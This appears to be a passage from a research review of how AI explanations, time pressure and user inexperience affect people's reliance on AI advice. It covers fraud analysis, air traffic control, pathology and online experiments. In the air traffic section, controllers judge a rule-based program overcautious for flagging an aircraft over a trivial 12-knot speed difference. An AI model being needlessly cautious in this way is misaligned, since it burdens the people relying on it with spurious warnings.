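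The chart may have been more useful than the table at the mine and the mill because it reflected the condition of the plant as well as the model. The model had learned to reconstruct normal sensor readings, and a sensor's contribution was the gap between its actual reading and the reconstructed one. A large gap gave the operators a place to start looking. They could also compare actual and expected readings on a graph, which their usual screens did not offer directly. But Dix and colleagues collected opinions in interviews of about 15 minutes, and did not test whether the operators found faults faster or more accurately.

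There is even less evidence from production lines. *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) compared two interfaces in a study of three experienced operators of an automotive press line. One interface gave only warnings and error codes, while the other added causes, cues about the AI's confidence and recommended repairs. Apak reports steadier trust and less effort with the fuller interface, but describes general patterns without statistical tests. The lower effort could also have come from the recommended repairs rather than the explanations.

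### Air traffic controllers

An air traffic controller needs to know whether an instruction to an aircraft is safe and fits the plans for the surrounding traffic. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) therefore chose to show which other aircraft had affected the software's decision, and any routes it had planned, rather than feature weights. They made this choice after discussions with controllers. Controllers then watched two programs direct simulated traffic and commented on what they saw. Hawk followed rules and chose one instruction at a time, while Falcon planned for all the aircraft together.

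The displays helped the controllers find specific faults. In one case, Hawk marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the speed difference was only 12 knots, too small to matter, and concluded that Hawk was overcautious. Ribeiro and colleagues imagined their doctor making this kind of check.

Falcon gave them more information, but they found it harder to interpret. With Hawk, they could quickly see which aircraft mattered, whereas with Falcon they also had to follow its plans for all the other flights. Even a program that was safe and easy to understand did not necessarily earn their trust, because they also judged whether it controlled traffic as a competent colleague would.

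These are preliminary findings from controllers who watched the programs and did not have to accept or reject their instructions. Procter and colleagues do not report how many took part and made no comparison without the displays. Still, the controllers' comments suggest seeing a program's reasons can justifiably lower trust in it. One controller described becoming steadily more negative about a program that repeatedly failed to plan early enough for a pair of aircraft.

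## What time pressure changes

Reading an explanation takes time, and checking it against the case takes more. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, fraud analysts took about 16 seconds longer per decision when they had SHAP explanations. An analyst with a long queue may not have that time, and an emergency doctor may have even less. Two experiments have tested LIME-style highlights with and without a time limit. In both, people were less accurate under the limit, and the highlights did not make up the difference.

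### Hotel reviews against the clock

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They copied much of Schemmer and colleagues' design, so each worker answered alone, saw a classifier's answer and then answered again. About a third saw only that answer, a third also saw LIME's highlights, and a third also saw a short text by ChatGPT. Haduong and Smith produced these texts by telling ChatGPT that a review was genuine, or that it was fake, and asking for the reasons in under 50 words. The texts therefore contained nothing about how the classifier worked, and ChatGPT could have generated reasons for either answer.

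Every worker judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three conditions:

- ordinary pay, with a bonus of 50 cents for each right answer
- a penalty, with the same bonus but a loss of 80 cents for each wrong answer
- a time limit, with the bonus only for right answers given within 30 seconds

In the timed condition, an on-screen clock counted down and then continued into negative numbers. Workers who ran out of time lost the bonus but could still answer. The classifier was 86% accurate overall, but Haduong and Smith chose reviews on which it was right only half the time.

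The table shows how RAIR (switching to correct advice) and RSR (keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice) changed from their levels under ordinary pay.

| | Penalty for errors | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | RAIR about the same, RSR lower | RAIR about the same, RSR lower |
| LIME | RAIR higher, RSR about the same | Both lower |
| Generated text | Both lower | Both lower |

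With generated text, RAIR and RSR both fell significantly (in the statistical sense) under the time limit, and RSR also fell significantly under the penalty. Haduong and Smith report no significant changes for LIME, but their study could easily have missed a real one, because each worker got right advice on only four reviews per condition and wrong advice on four. Workers judging such reviews alone are right about half the time, so RAIR and RSR are each based on roughly two cases per person per condition.

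Even under ordinary pay, RAIR was lower with LIME than without explanations. Schemmer and colleagues had found a borderline significant rise, from 30% to 39%, with almost the same set-up. Haduong and Smith suggest that the highlights made the classifier look unreliable. For example, LIME marked the word "is" as a sign of a genuine review, while many workers were looking for typos and odd punctuation. But Haduong and Smith report no significant difference in RAIR between the explanation groups, so the two experiments' results may differ only by chance.

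Workers took about 30 seconds per review with no time limit and about 20 seconds with a 30-second limit, so on average they left about ten seconds of the allowed time unused. Haduong and Smith attribute the poorer results to this rushing. If operators react the same way, a visible countdown could reduce their care more than the deadline requires.

The penalty instead made workers spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. With LIME, RAIR recovered somewhat under the penalty but did not exceed that of workers who saw no explanation under ordinary pay. Perhaps people need time and a reason to concentrate before they can benefit from highlighted words, but a change this uncertain is weak support for that idea.

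### Whether hurried people followed the AI more

Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit made people rely more heavily on the AI. One worker wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it." The fall in RSR fits this conclusion, because people who accept more of the AI's answers will abandon more of their own right ones. But they should also accept more of the AI's right answers, which would raise RAIR, so the fall in RAIR does not fit.

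Some arithmetic shows what the two falls do imply. When a person and the AI disagree in a two-choice task, RAIR is the share of right advice the person follows, and 1 − RSR is the share of wrong advice. The gap between the two shares measures how well the person tells good advice from bad:

gap = RAIR − (1 − RSR) = RAIR + RSR − 1

In Schemmer and colleagues' study, LIME users followed 39% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice. Suppose a deadline changed both figures to 35%. RAIR would fall from 0.39 to 0.35 and RSR from 0.69 to 0.65. Users would no longer be better than chance at choosing when to follow the AI, though they would follow it as often as before if right and wrong advice were equally common among their disagreements with it.

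When RAIR and RSR both fall, people have become worse at judging the advice, whether or not they follow it more. This could happen if people take different shortcuts instead of using the highlights to judge the advice. One worker might accept whatever the AI says, like the one who "just went with it", while another keeps their first answer because changing it would take time.

Some evidence supports the second shortcut. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) set separate time limits for giving a first answer and for weighing the AI's suggestion. The tasks were spatial reasoning and estimating how many objects were in a picture. People generally kept their first answers, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of a shorter limit on the first answer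 varied by task.

When applying results from judge-advisor experiments to a workplace, it matters whether people form their own answer before they see the advice. Participants in these experiments do, so someone who runs short of time can leave that answer unchanged. A fraud analyst who sees the payment and the recommendation together has no earlier answer to keep, and accepting the recommendation is the easiest thing to do in a hurry.

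### Faster answers in a picture puzzle

The other experiment showed the recommendation together with the case. In a master's thesis, *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, Greinecker (2025) had 239 people search "Where's Waldo?" pictures for a small figure hidden in a crowd. An AI suggested whether Waldo was in the picture. One group saw only the suggestion, while the other three also saw the AI's confidence, highlights in the style of LIME, or both. Half of each person's decisions had a time limit. The highlights were mock-ups not computed by LIME, so the results show how people respond to such highlights, but not whether LIME's own output would help.

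Under the time limit, people gave fewer right answers and felt less confident, but they trusted the AI more and complied with its suggestions more often. With the highlights, people also trusted the AI more, complied more often and answered faster, but they did not get more answers right.

The highlights increased compliance mainly when Waldo was in the picture, both when the AI correctly said he was there and when it wrongly said he was not. Agreeing with the AI produced a right answer in the first case and a wrong answer in the second, which may be why the extra compliance did not improve accuracy.

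A highlight can help a person confirm that something is present by showing them where to look. To confirm that something is absent, they have to search everywhere else too, and someone in a hurry is likely to accept the AI's answer instead. Greinecker compares this to a doctor who accepts an AI's suggestion that a scan shows no tumour when there is one. The heat maps that improved factory inspection could have the same weakness. If the AI overlooks a defect, an inspector with no time to search the rest of the board would probably pass the board.

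### Hurrying with the same explanations throughout

Other researchers have varied the time available but kept the explanations the same. Their experiments show how a deadline affects people who have explanations, but can't show whether the explanations help under pressure.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which online participants were given logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. The screen listed each alien's symptoms and the rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored one point, a suitable but second-best one half a point, and the rest nothing. The AI averaged 0.70 points. It explained each recommendation with an intermediate symptom that led to the recommended medicine.

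The larger experiment had 316 participants, who each worked for 20 minutes. Half of the conditions had no timers. In the other half, participants saw one timer for the whole session and another for each puzzle, with a recommended maximum of 60 seconds that they could exceed. The table gives the averages without and with the timers.

| | Time per puzzle | Score per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
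| No AI, no timers | 86 s | 0.66 | – |
| No AI, timers | 44 s | 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle, no timers | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% |
| Advice shown with the puzzle, timers | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer, no timers | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% |
| Advice shown after a first answer, timers | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |

"Bad advice" here includes second-best medicines as well as wrong ones. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, the timers significantly raised the share of bad advice that people followed, by 18 percentage points. When people had to answer before seeing the advice, the share rose by only 8 points. Swaroop and colleagues expected this difference because of anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure or suggestion one sees and adjust away from it with effort. People who are short of time may stop adjusting sooner.

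Part of the 18-point rise may not be due to the AI, because the count includes mistakes people would have made alone, and people make more mistakes when hurried. Participants without AI scored 0.66 when they could take their time and 0.51 with the timers.

Those scores also show why relying on the AI can be sensible when time is short. Timers lowered scores by 0.03 points per puzzle for people with advice and by 0.15 for people without it. At the average speeds in the table, someone who saw the advice with the puzzle would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers and score roughly 12 points. With timers, they would finish about 29 and score roughly 22. They would also miss about 8 points through mistakes, up from 4. Working faster is therefore worthwhile for a queue of minor cases, but not when each mistake can kill a patient.

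The smaller experiment, with 159 participants, suggests that people keep hurrying after time pressure ends. Participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who began without timers slowed down much less in their next untimed block, after a timed one. Perhaps for this reason, participants agreed with bad advice only slightly more often with timers than without (56% against 51%), a difference that could be due to chance. If a bank makes its analysts rush through busy periods, they might check no more carefully when the queue is short. The same carry-over could have hidden some of the effect of time pressure in Haduong and Smith's experiment, where every worker also did both timed and untimed reviews.

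Experts rely more on AI under a deadline too, though the only measured change is small. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI's estimate always came with markings on the cells it had detected and typical examples that explained its reasoning.

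For each image, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how far the expert had moved towards the AI:

weight on AI = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

If an expert first says 30%, the AI says 50% and the expert's final estimate is 40%, the weight on the AI's estimate is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a significant difference (p = 0.017). In this example, that increase would move the final estimate from 39.6% to 40.8%, only 1.2 percentage points.

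The formula does not account for direction, so a change away from the AI's estimate also registers as some reliance on it. A separate regression that does account for direction gave a similar result. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, although Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

They also counted how often a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the total, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (7%) with the countdown and the same number without it. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Hurried experts were misled no more often. Their errors seemed to be larger, but 19 cases in each condition are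 too few to be sure.

As in the alien puzzles, the AI made up for much of the accuracy people lost by rushing. The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they worked with it. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a countdown on every image is artificial, because pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases they have to finish.

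Researchers sometimes overstate how consistent this evidence is. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much programmers rely on AI tools, refers to "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance and cites all three research groups. It then uses this assumption to test its measure, checking whether people with one hour for a coding task score higher than people with four. The larger alien experiment and the pathology study support the assumption, but Haduong and Smith's fall in RAIR does not, nor does Cao and colleagues' finding that people followed the AI more when they had longer to consider its suggestion. Rosbach and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. Time pressure seems to increase reliance most clearly when the recommendation is on the screen from the start, as it usually is for operators.

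### Hard decisions and several tasks at once

Operators can also be short of attention when they have no deadline. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) used caps that recorded the brain's electrical activity to estimate how hard each decision was for each of 34 participants. The participants had to recognise objects in pictures obscured by varying amounts of visual noise. They had six seconds to answer alone, then saw the AI's answer and chose again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and in half the experiment its answer came with heat maps of the areas of the picture that had influenced it.

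When the recordings showed low mental workload, people relied on the AI appropriately, and the two together did better than either alone. When workload was high, people accepted too much wrong advice, and the two together no longer outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. The heat maps made no significant difference in either case.

The pictures varied in difficulty, but everyone had the same six seconds, so the result can't show what a tighter deadline would do. It also doesn't explain why the heat maps failed on the hard pictures. People may have had too little time to use them, or a patch of colour over a blurred shape may not help anyone tell whether it is a boat or an aeroplane, however long they look.

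Control-room operators often handle several tasks at once. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) simulated this with 30 people who commanded drones while handling other tasks. On one task, an AI raised alerts and offered basic explanations of them. As the workload grew, people relied more on the alerts and verified fewer of them, even though many were false alarms.

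Operators with a heavier workload cut back on verifying the alerts, but did not significantly change how often they used the explanations. Only the priority of the task affected their use of explanations. A manager who saw steady use of explanations in the software's logs might wrongly conclude that busy operators were still being careful.

### The step that a deadline removes

When time is short, checking is probably the easiest step to skip. Suppose a fraud analyst needs 15 seconds to read the details of a payment, 5 seconds to read LIME's list and 30 seconds to look up whether the customer has travelled before. With a minute per payment, the analyst can do all three. With 25 seconds, the analyst can read the details and the list but can't look up the customer's travel history. The entry "new country +0.54" still counts against the payment, and the analyst can't find out whether there is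 an innocent reason for it.

In Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. A deadline makes each second of checking matter more, because it takes time from the rest of the case or from the next one. An explanation should therefore remain most useful under time pressure if a person can check it at a glance, as when a proposed path through a maze visibly crosses a wall.

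An explanation can be easy to check and still not show whether the advice is good. The reasons in the alien puzzles were easy to verify, yet people followed more bad advice when they were hurried. Swaroop and colleagues had deliberately included second-best medicines. A participant could quickly confirm that such a medicine suited the alien, but had to work through the remaining rules to find out that another was better. A hurried fraud analyst may likewise stop after confirming that a payment came from a new country.

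Operators won't necessarily go back to checking when the deadline is removed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that many participants in an online study spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. Extra time may also make people rely more on their own judgment without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis, people who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong, but less likely to correct a wrong answer when the advice was right. This is only a correlation, and people may have taken longer because they already doubted the AI.

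Some tools might not produce an explanation in time. LIME took 14.6 seconds per case for the large tabular model that Eisenberg and colleagues tested, longer than the pathologists' entire countdown.

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on research needs for military and other operational settings, doubts that explanations help much during fast-moving work. It holds that they mainly help operators understand the system better for later occasions, while decisions in the moment depend on a display of the system's current activity. On that view, a fraud analyst would get more from studying LIME's lists after the rush than from reading them during it, provided the lists describe the model well enough to be worth studying.

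## How explanations affect people new to the model

An operator can be new to a model, to AI in general, to the task, or to all three. A fraud analyst with ten years' experience is new to the model when the bank replaces it. A colleague who has never worked with AI advice is new to AI, and a trainee is new to judging payments.

Most experiments test people who have never used the model before and who use it for less than an hour during the study. These experiments can't show how newcomers differ from people who have used the model for months. A few studies provide some evidence on this difference by comparing people with different experience of AI or the task, or by measuring trust over a series of decisions.

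### People new to AI

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* compares people with and without experience of AI. Its 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, family background and tuition debts. For each of 15 students they gave an answer, saw an AI's prediction and answered again, without learning who was right. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw which data had most influenced it, shown as coloured highlights in the table, as a bar chart or as written text.

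People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. The paper treats switching as a sign of trust, although switching measures reliance. The table splits the figures by whether people said they had used AI before.

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to AI, all versions | 51.0% | 40.2% | 10.8 points |
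| New to AI, text | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3.4 points |
| Used AI before, all versions | 47.1% | 32.3% | 14.8 points |
| Used AI before, text | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14.2 points |
| Used AI before, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% | −6.0 points |

Text explanations were especially persuasive to people new to AI, who followed the AI far more but hardly distinguished its good advice from its bad. With text, they switched to correct advice 26 points more often than their average across all versions, and to wrong advice 33 points more often.

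People with AI experience were more cautious about text explanations, but experience did not keep them from being misled by bar charts, the usual way to show LIME or SHAP weights. When experienced people saw a bar chart, they followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice.

These breakdowns are descriptive, but a statistical test supports the difference for text. Among people new to AI, text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval about 2 to 22). For people who had used AI before, the same estimates imply a factor of about 1.8. Some of the effect may not come from the text, because the text and bar-chart groups took part in a later round with a different AI, which was equally accurate but may have made different mistakes.

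Many participants barely looked at the explanations, spending less than five seconds on them in 45% of cases. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the answer that contradicted the AI, and 87% of people didn't follow it. That case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so they had little reason to read on. Across all cases, people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them. An analyst who behaves the same way will pay less attention to the list when the model agrees with them, even if both are wrong.

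*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) used the same task and found that experience with AI had no effect on trust scores or reliance. It tested only highlights, and experience had mattered mainly with text, so this does not contradict the earlier result. The people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction were probably the same ones as in the earlier analysis, since the groups match in size and design, so the study isn't an independent check.

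Spillner and colleagues added 152 people who saw the prediction straight away, as most operators do. On a five-point scale, the groups' average trust was:

| | Without explanations | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Answered before seeing the prediction | 3.20 | 3.34 |
| Saw the prediction straight away | 3.25 | 3.09 |

The effect of highlights differed significantly between the two procedures. An explanation that raises newcomers' trust in a two-step experiment may therefore not raise it at work, and may even lower it.

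### People new to the task

Someone who doesn't know the task can't easily see when the model is wrong. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested this with photographs of insects and spiders. They analysed data from 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology for at least a year. The others knew little about the subject, but most were computing students, so they were new to the task but not necessarily to AI.

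Everyone reviewed the same 40 photographs with a simulated classifier's labels, of which 19 were right and 21 wrong. An entomologist had marked the parts of each animal that she would use to identify it, and these marks served as the explanations. Half the participants saw all the right labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust after every five photographs.

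The order made no significant difference to the novices. They overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both cases and trusted it more than the experts did. One would expect this if they missed most of the errors, since to a novice a mark on a butterfly's wing looks equally reasonable beside the right species name or the wrong one.

Among the experts, early errors often kept trust low even after the classifier improved. Of the 28 who saw the correct labels first, 21 said that their trust began high and then fell, as it should have. Of the 27 who saw the wrong labels first, only 8 said that their trust rose when the classifier improved, and 11 said they never trusted it. One expert noticed the improvement but found the earlier mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. Since everyone saw explanations, the experiment can't show whether explanations strengthened or weakened these first impressions.

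Novices sometimes trust an AI less than experts do. In Spillner and colleagues' study of student predictions, people who said they knew less about the subject reported lower trust, although they relied on the AI about as much. The quality of the advice may explain why this result differs from the insect study. The insect classifier was wrong more often than right, so people who knew more had reason to doubt it. The student predictions were 73% accurate, so people who could judge the data would often have seen the AI agree with them. In both studies, knowledge of the task seems to have raised or lowered trust as the AI's accuracy warranted.

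### How first impressions last

The insect study suggests that early errors matter only to people who can recognise them. If so, they should also affect ordinary users on an everyday task. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 110 students used an AI that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and ingredients. The students had to decide whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as a limit on how often they used pineapple. Four rules involved things the AI recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Some students saw the AI's strengths first, and others saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, which included the video segments behind each answer and the AI's confidence.

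Students who saw the AI's strengths first made significantly more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on the AI too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. The order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in mistakes.

Explanations did not remove this effect or significantly reduce mistakes. They also did not help students predict what the AI would do with new video frames. Students who had seen explanations predicted 59.9% of its answers correctly and the others 60.1%, compared with 50% expected from guessing. But those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions. Such confidence is risky for people new to a model because they have had little chance to discover that it is unfounded.

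Order effects can also be small. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) reports two experiments, with 713 participants in total, in which people gave feedback to correct a model. The order of the model's outputs had only small effects on the quality of their feedback and on how much they agreed with the model. Perhaps having to correct the model made people judge each output on its merits. An operator who only has to accept or reject a recommendation may look less closely.

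### Trust over repeated use

*Second chance for a first impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) examined whether a bad start with an automated adviser still matters days later. The study followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants did two searches, each for the one house out of 12 that met a client's requirements. They could ask the adviser, which gave no explanations. The adviser was either right or wrong throughout a session, and eight groups covered every possible sequence of good and bad sessions.

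Trust fell significantly whenever a bad session followed a good one. People who had only one good session reported significantly more trust on average if it came first than if it came last, and only those who had it first reported significantly more than people who never had one. The average covers all three sessions, so an early good session had longer to influence it. Among people with two good sessions, the order made no significant difference. When a bad first session was followed by two good ones, trust rose after each good session. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that people may forgive early mistakes if the system seems to be learning.

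First impressions had a clearer effect on whether people asked for advice than on whether they accepted it. In the group whose only good session came first, 85% still asked for advice in the last search of the second session, although the adviser was now wrong. Only 32% of those who asked submitted the house it suggested. Across all groups, people submitted the suggested house 62% of the time when the adviser was right and 15% of the time when it was wrong.

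They could be this selective because they could check the advice by comparing the house's details with the client's requirements. A fraud analyst has no such quick check, so someone who forms a favourable first impression of a fraud model may go on accepting its mistakes as well as asking for its advice.

People's trust can also grow over a much shorter series of decisions. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice*, had participants estimate the jail sentences in 20 criminal cases, each time before and after seeing an AI's advice. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy and whether its explanations were human-like or abstract. Trust and reliance were higher with the more accurate AI. Trust in that AI rose over the 20 cases, and reliance did not decline.

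The explanations seem to have mattered less than accuracy. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, an earlier paper on the same task, reports that human-like explanations had no general effect on trust. But both papers compare two kinds of explanation, so they can't show how trust would have developed without explanations.

### What a newcomer can't tell from a list

A newcomer to the model doesn't know which reasons tend to appear beside wrong flags. Suppose the bank knows that, of 200 past flags, 160 were right and 40 were wrong. "Age of account" was the top reason for 8 of the right flags and 12 of the wrong ones.

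| Top reason | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of account | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Anything else | 152 | 28 | 84% |
| All flags | 160 | 40 | 80% |

An analyst who knows these figures should be suspicious when "age of account" is first on the list. A newcomer who knows only that 80% of flags are right has no reason to treat that flag differently from any other. The explanation may even sound sensible, since fraudsters often use new accounts.

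Newcomers can't tell what is normal for the model either. "Age of account" tops one list in ten, but there is a 12% chance that it won't top any of the first 20 lists an analyst sees, so it may look rare when it finally does. In Jesus and colleagues' fraud experiment, one feature appeared in 90% of LIME's lists, and an analyst seeing their first list could easily mistake it for a special reason to suspect the payment.

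Using the model for longer solves only part of this problem. After reading a few hundred lists, the analyst will know which reasons are common, but not which ones go with mistakes unless someone reports the outcomes. In the example, 20 flags would include about two with "age of account" at the top. Even if the bank reported those outcomes immediately, there would be a 16% chance that both flags were right, which would make the reason look reliable. Practice on old cases with known outcomes could give newcomers some of this experience in advance.

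Newcomers to a model differ in what they already know. An experienced analyst can still judge a flagged payment independently, whereas a trainee may have little to go on except the model's flag and the reasons given for it. Someone new to AI may misread the explanation's weights as probabilities.

### Trust when there is no time to build it

Some operators have to use an unfamiliar system in an emergency. Researchers who study temporary human teams call the trust this requires "swift trust", a term that Meyerson, Weick and Kramer introduced in 1996. It forms quickly and out of necessity between people with no shared history, who base it on cues such as a colleague's role and apparent competence.

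In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose software that would support swift trust in AI by adapting explanations to the operator. The software would estimate the operator's workload, stress and mood from sensor readings such as brain activity, heart rate and eye movements. It would combine these estimates with the AI's recent performance to rate the operator's trust as low, medium or high. An overloaded operator of a rescue drone might hear only "Clear path detected. High certainty." Longer explanations would wait until the operator was calmer.

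Fernando and colleagues offer this as a design idea. They cite earlier research linking trust to workload, stress and performance, but they report no experiment and leave testing to future work. Short messages for busy people sound sensible, but it is less clear that the software should try to raise trust. One of its rules treats high workload as a sign of low trust. In the brain-recording experiment by Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, people under high workload accepted too much wrong advice, so reassuring them could lead them to accept even more. Fernando and colleagues also suggest reassuring explanations and signs of confidence when the AI performs badly, although that is when operators most need to doubt it. They acknowledge that such a system would need safeguards against misplaced trust.

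None of these studies examines newness to the model, time pressure and LIME together, and neither do the two experiments that tested LIME-style highlights with a time limit. Rosbach and colleagues come close, because they examined both pathologists' years of experience and the effect of a countdown. But years in the profession measure experience with the task rather than the model, and their AI's explanations did not come from LIME.

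The separate results can't simply be added together, because a hurried newcomer might accept every flag, or might ignore an unfamiliar list and decide alone. A bank could test this by giving new and experienced users the same payments, with and without LIME and with and without a time limit, and counting how many right and wrong flags each group accepted.

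## What works better than a list of features

Researchers have tested several other aids that might help an operator tell whether a particular recommendation is right. Some give people different information, such as the model's confidence or a second opinion. Others add no information but try to make people think harder before they accept a recommendation.

### The model's confidence in this case

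Most classifiers produce a probability with each answer, which software can display as a confidence score. A low score shows the operator that the answer may be wrong, which a list of weights does not do directly.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested both confidence scores and explanations. Participants used eight facts, such as age and occupation, to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned over $50,000. They practiced on 20 cases with feedback, then judged 40 more. For each of the 40, they answered alone and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half of the 72 participants also saw how often the model was right on similar people, for example "9 times out of 10".

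People who saw this message switched to the model's answer significantly more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. Zhang and colleagues sorted the cases by confidence rather than by whether the model was right, but they had checked that the confidence scores matched the model's real accuracy, so people who followed the confident answers were following better advice.

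Another nine people saw a bar chart of SHAP weights instead. They switched about equally often at every level of confidence, although Zhang and colleagues had thought that a chart with no dominant bar might warn people of a doubtful case. The two comparison groups also had nine people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

Neither aid made people's final answers more accurate. The model was right 75% of the time and people alone 65%, and both tended to make errors on the same cases. This overlap matters because deferring to a model when it is confident helps only if people do better than the model on the remaining cases. Suppose a fraud model is confident about half of all payments and is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest, or 80% overall. An analyst follows it when it is confident and decides the other payments alone. Overall accuracy is 82.5% if the analyst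 gets 70% of the other payments right, but 77.5% if the analyst gets only 60% right, which is worse than following the model every time.

Confidence scores also have to be accurate, and those from different models may not be comparable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates built by different developers. Each team gave its own answer and then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AIs. When asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When teams based a revised answer on the confidence scores, they were right only 52% of the time.

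The benefit also seems to depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people ten visual puzzles and an AI that was right on six of them. People who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5% of its mistakes, while those who saw a language model's written explanation corrected 16.2%. The probability group also followed less of the AI's right advice (75.8% against 84.2%). Each group had only 20 people, and neither difference was statistically significant. On law-school admission questions, people who saw probabilities answered 47.0% correctly, while those who saw only the AI's answer did slightly better, at 48.5%.

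Software can also use the model's confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the person's. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the person's answer had stood otherwise. They calculated this afterwards from the same people's answers, so it needs a fresh test. The online retailer in the fraud experiments already settled most clear cases automatically, so the model's confidence may have given its analysts little extra information.

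### Making people decide first or wait

A cognitive forcing function interrupts people before they can accept advice. This may get them to use what they already know, although it adds no new information about the case or the model.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed data from 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals. They had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Its explanations gave the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour, and the researchers meant them to be comparable to those from methods such as SHAP.

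Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation straight away. In the three forcing designs, people had to answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice straight away | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
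| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy did not improve, apparently because people caught more mistakes but also missed some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice straight away and about 67% with the forcing designs. One of the ordinary designs also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, and this worked no better than the explanation alone.

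Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average, they trusted the system and wanted to use it only slightly less, and these differences could be due to chance. But the people who liked or trusted the system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A bank that chose a design by asking its analysts which they preferred might therefore choose badly. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher who thinks professionals in fields such as healthcare may tolerate such interruptions better than consumers do.

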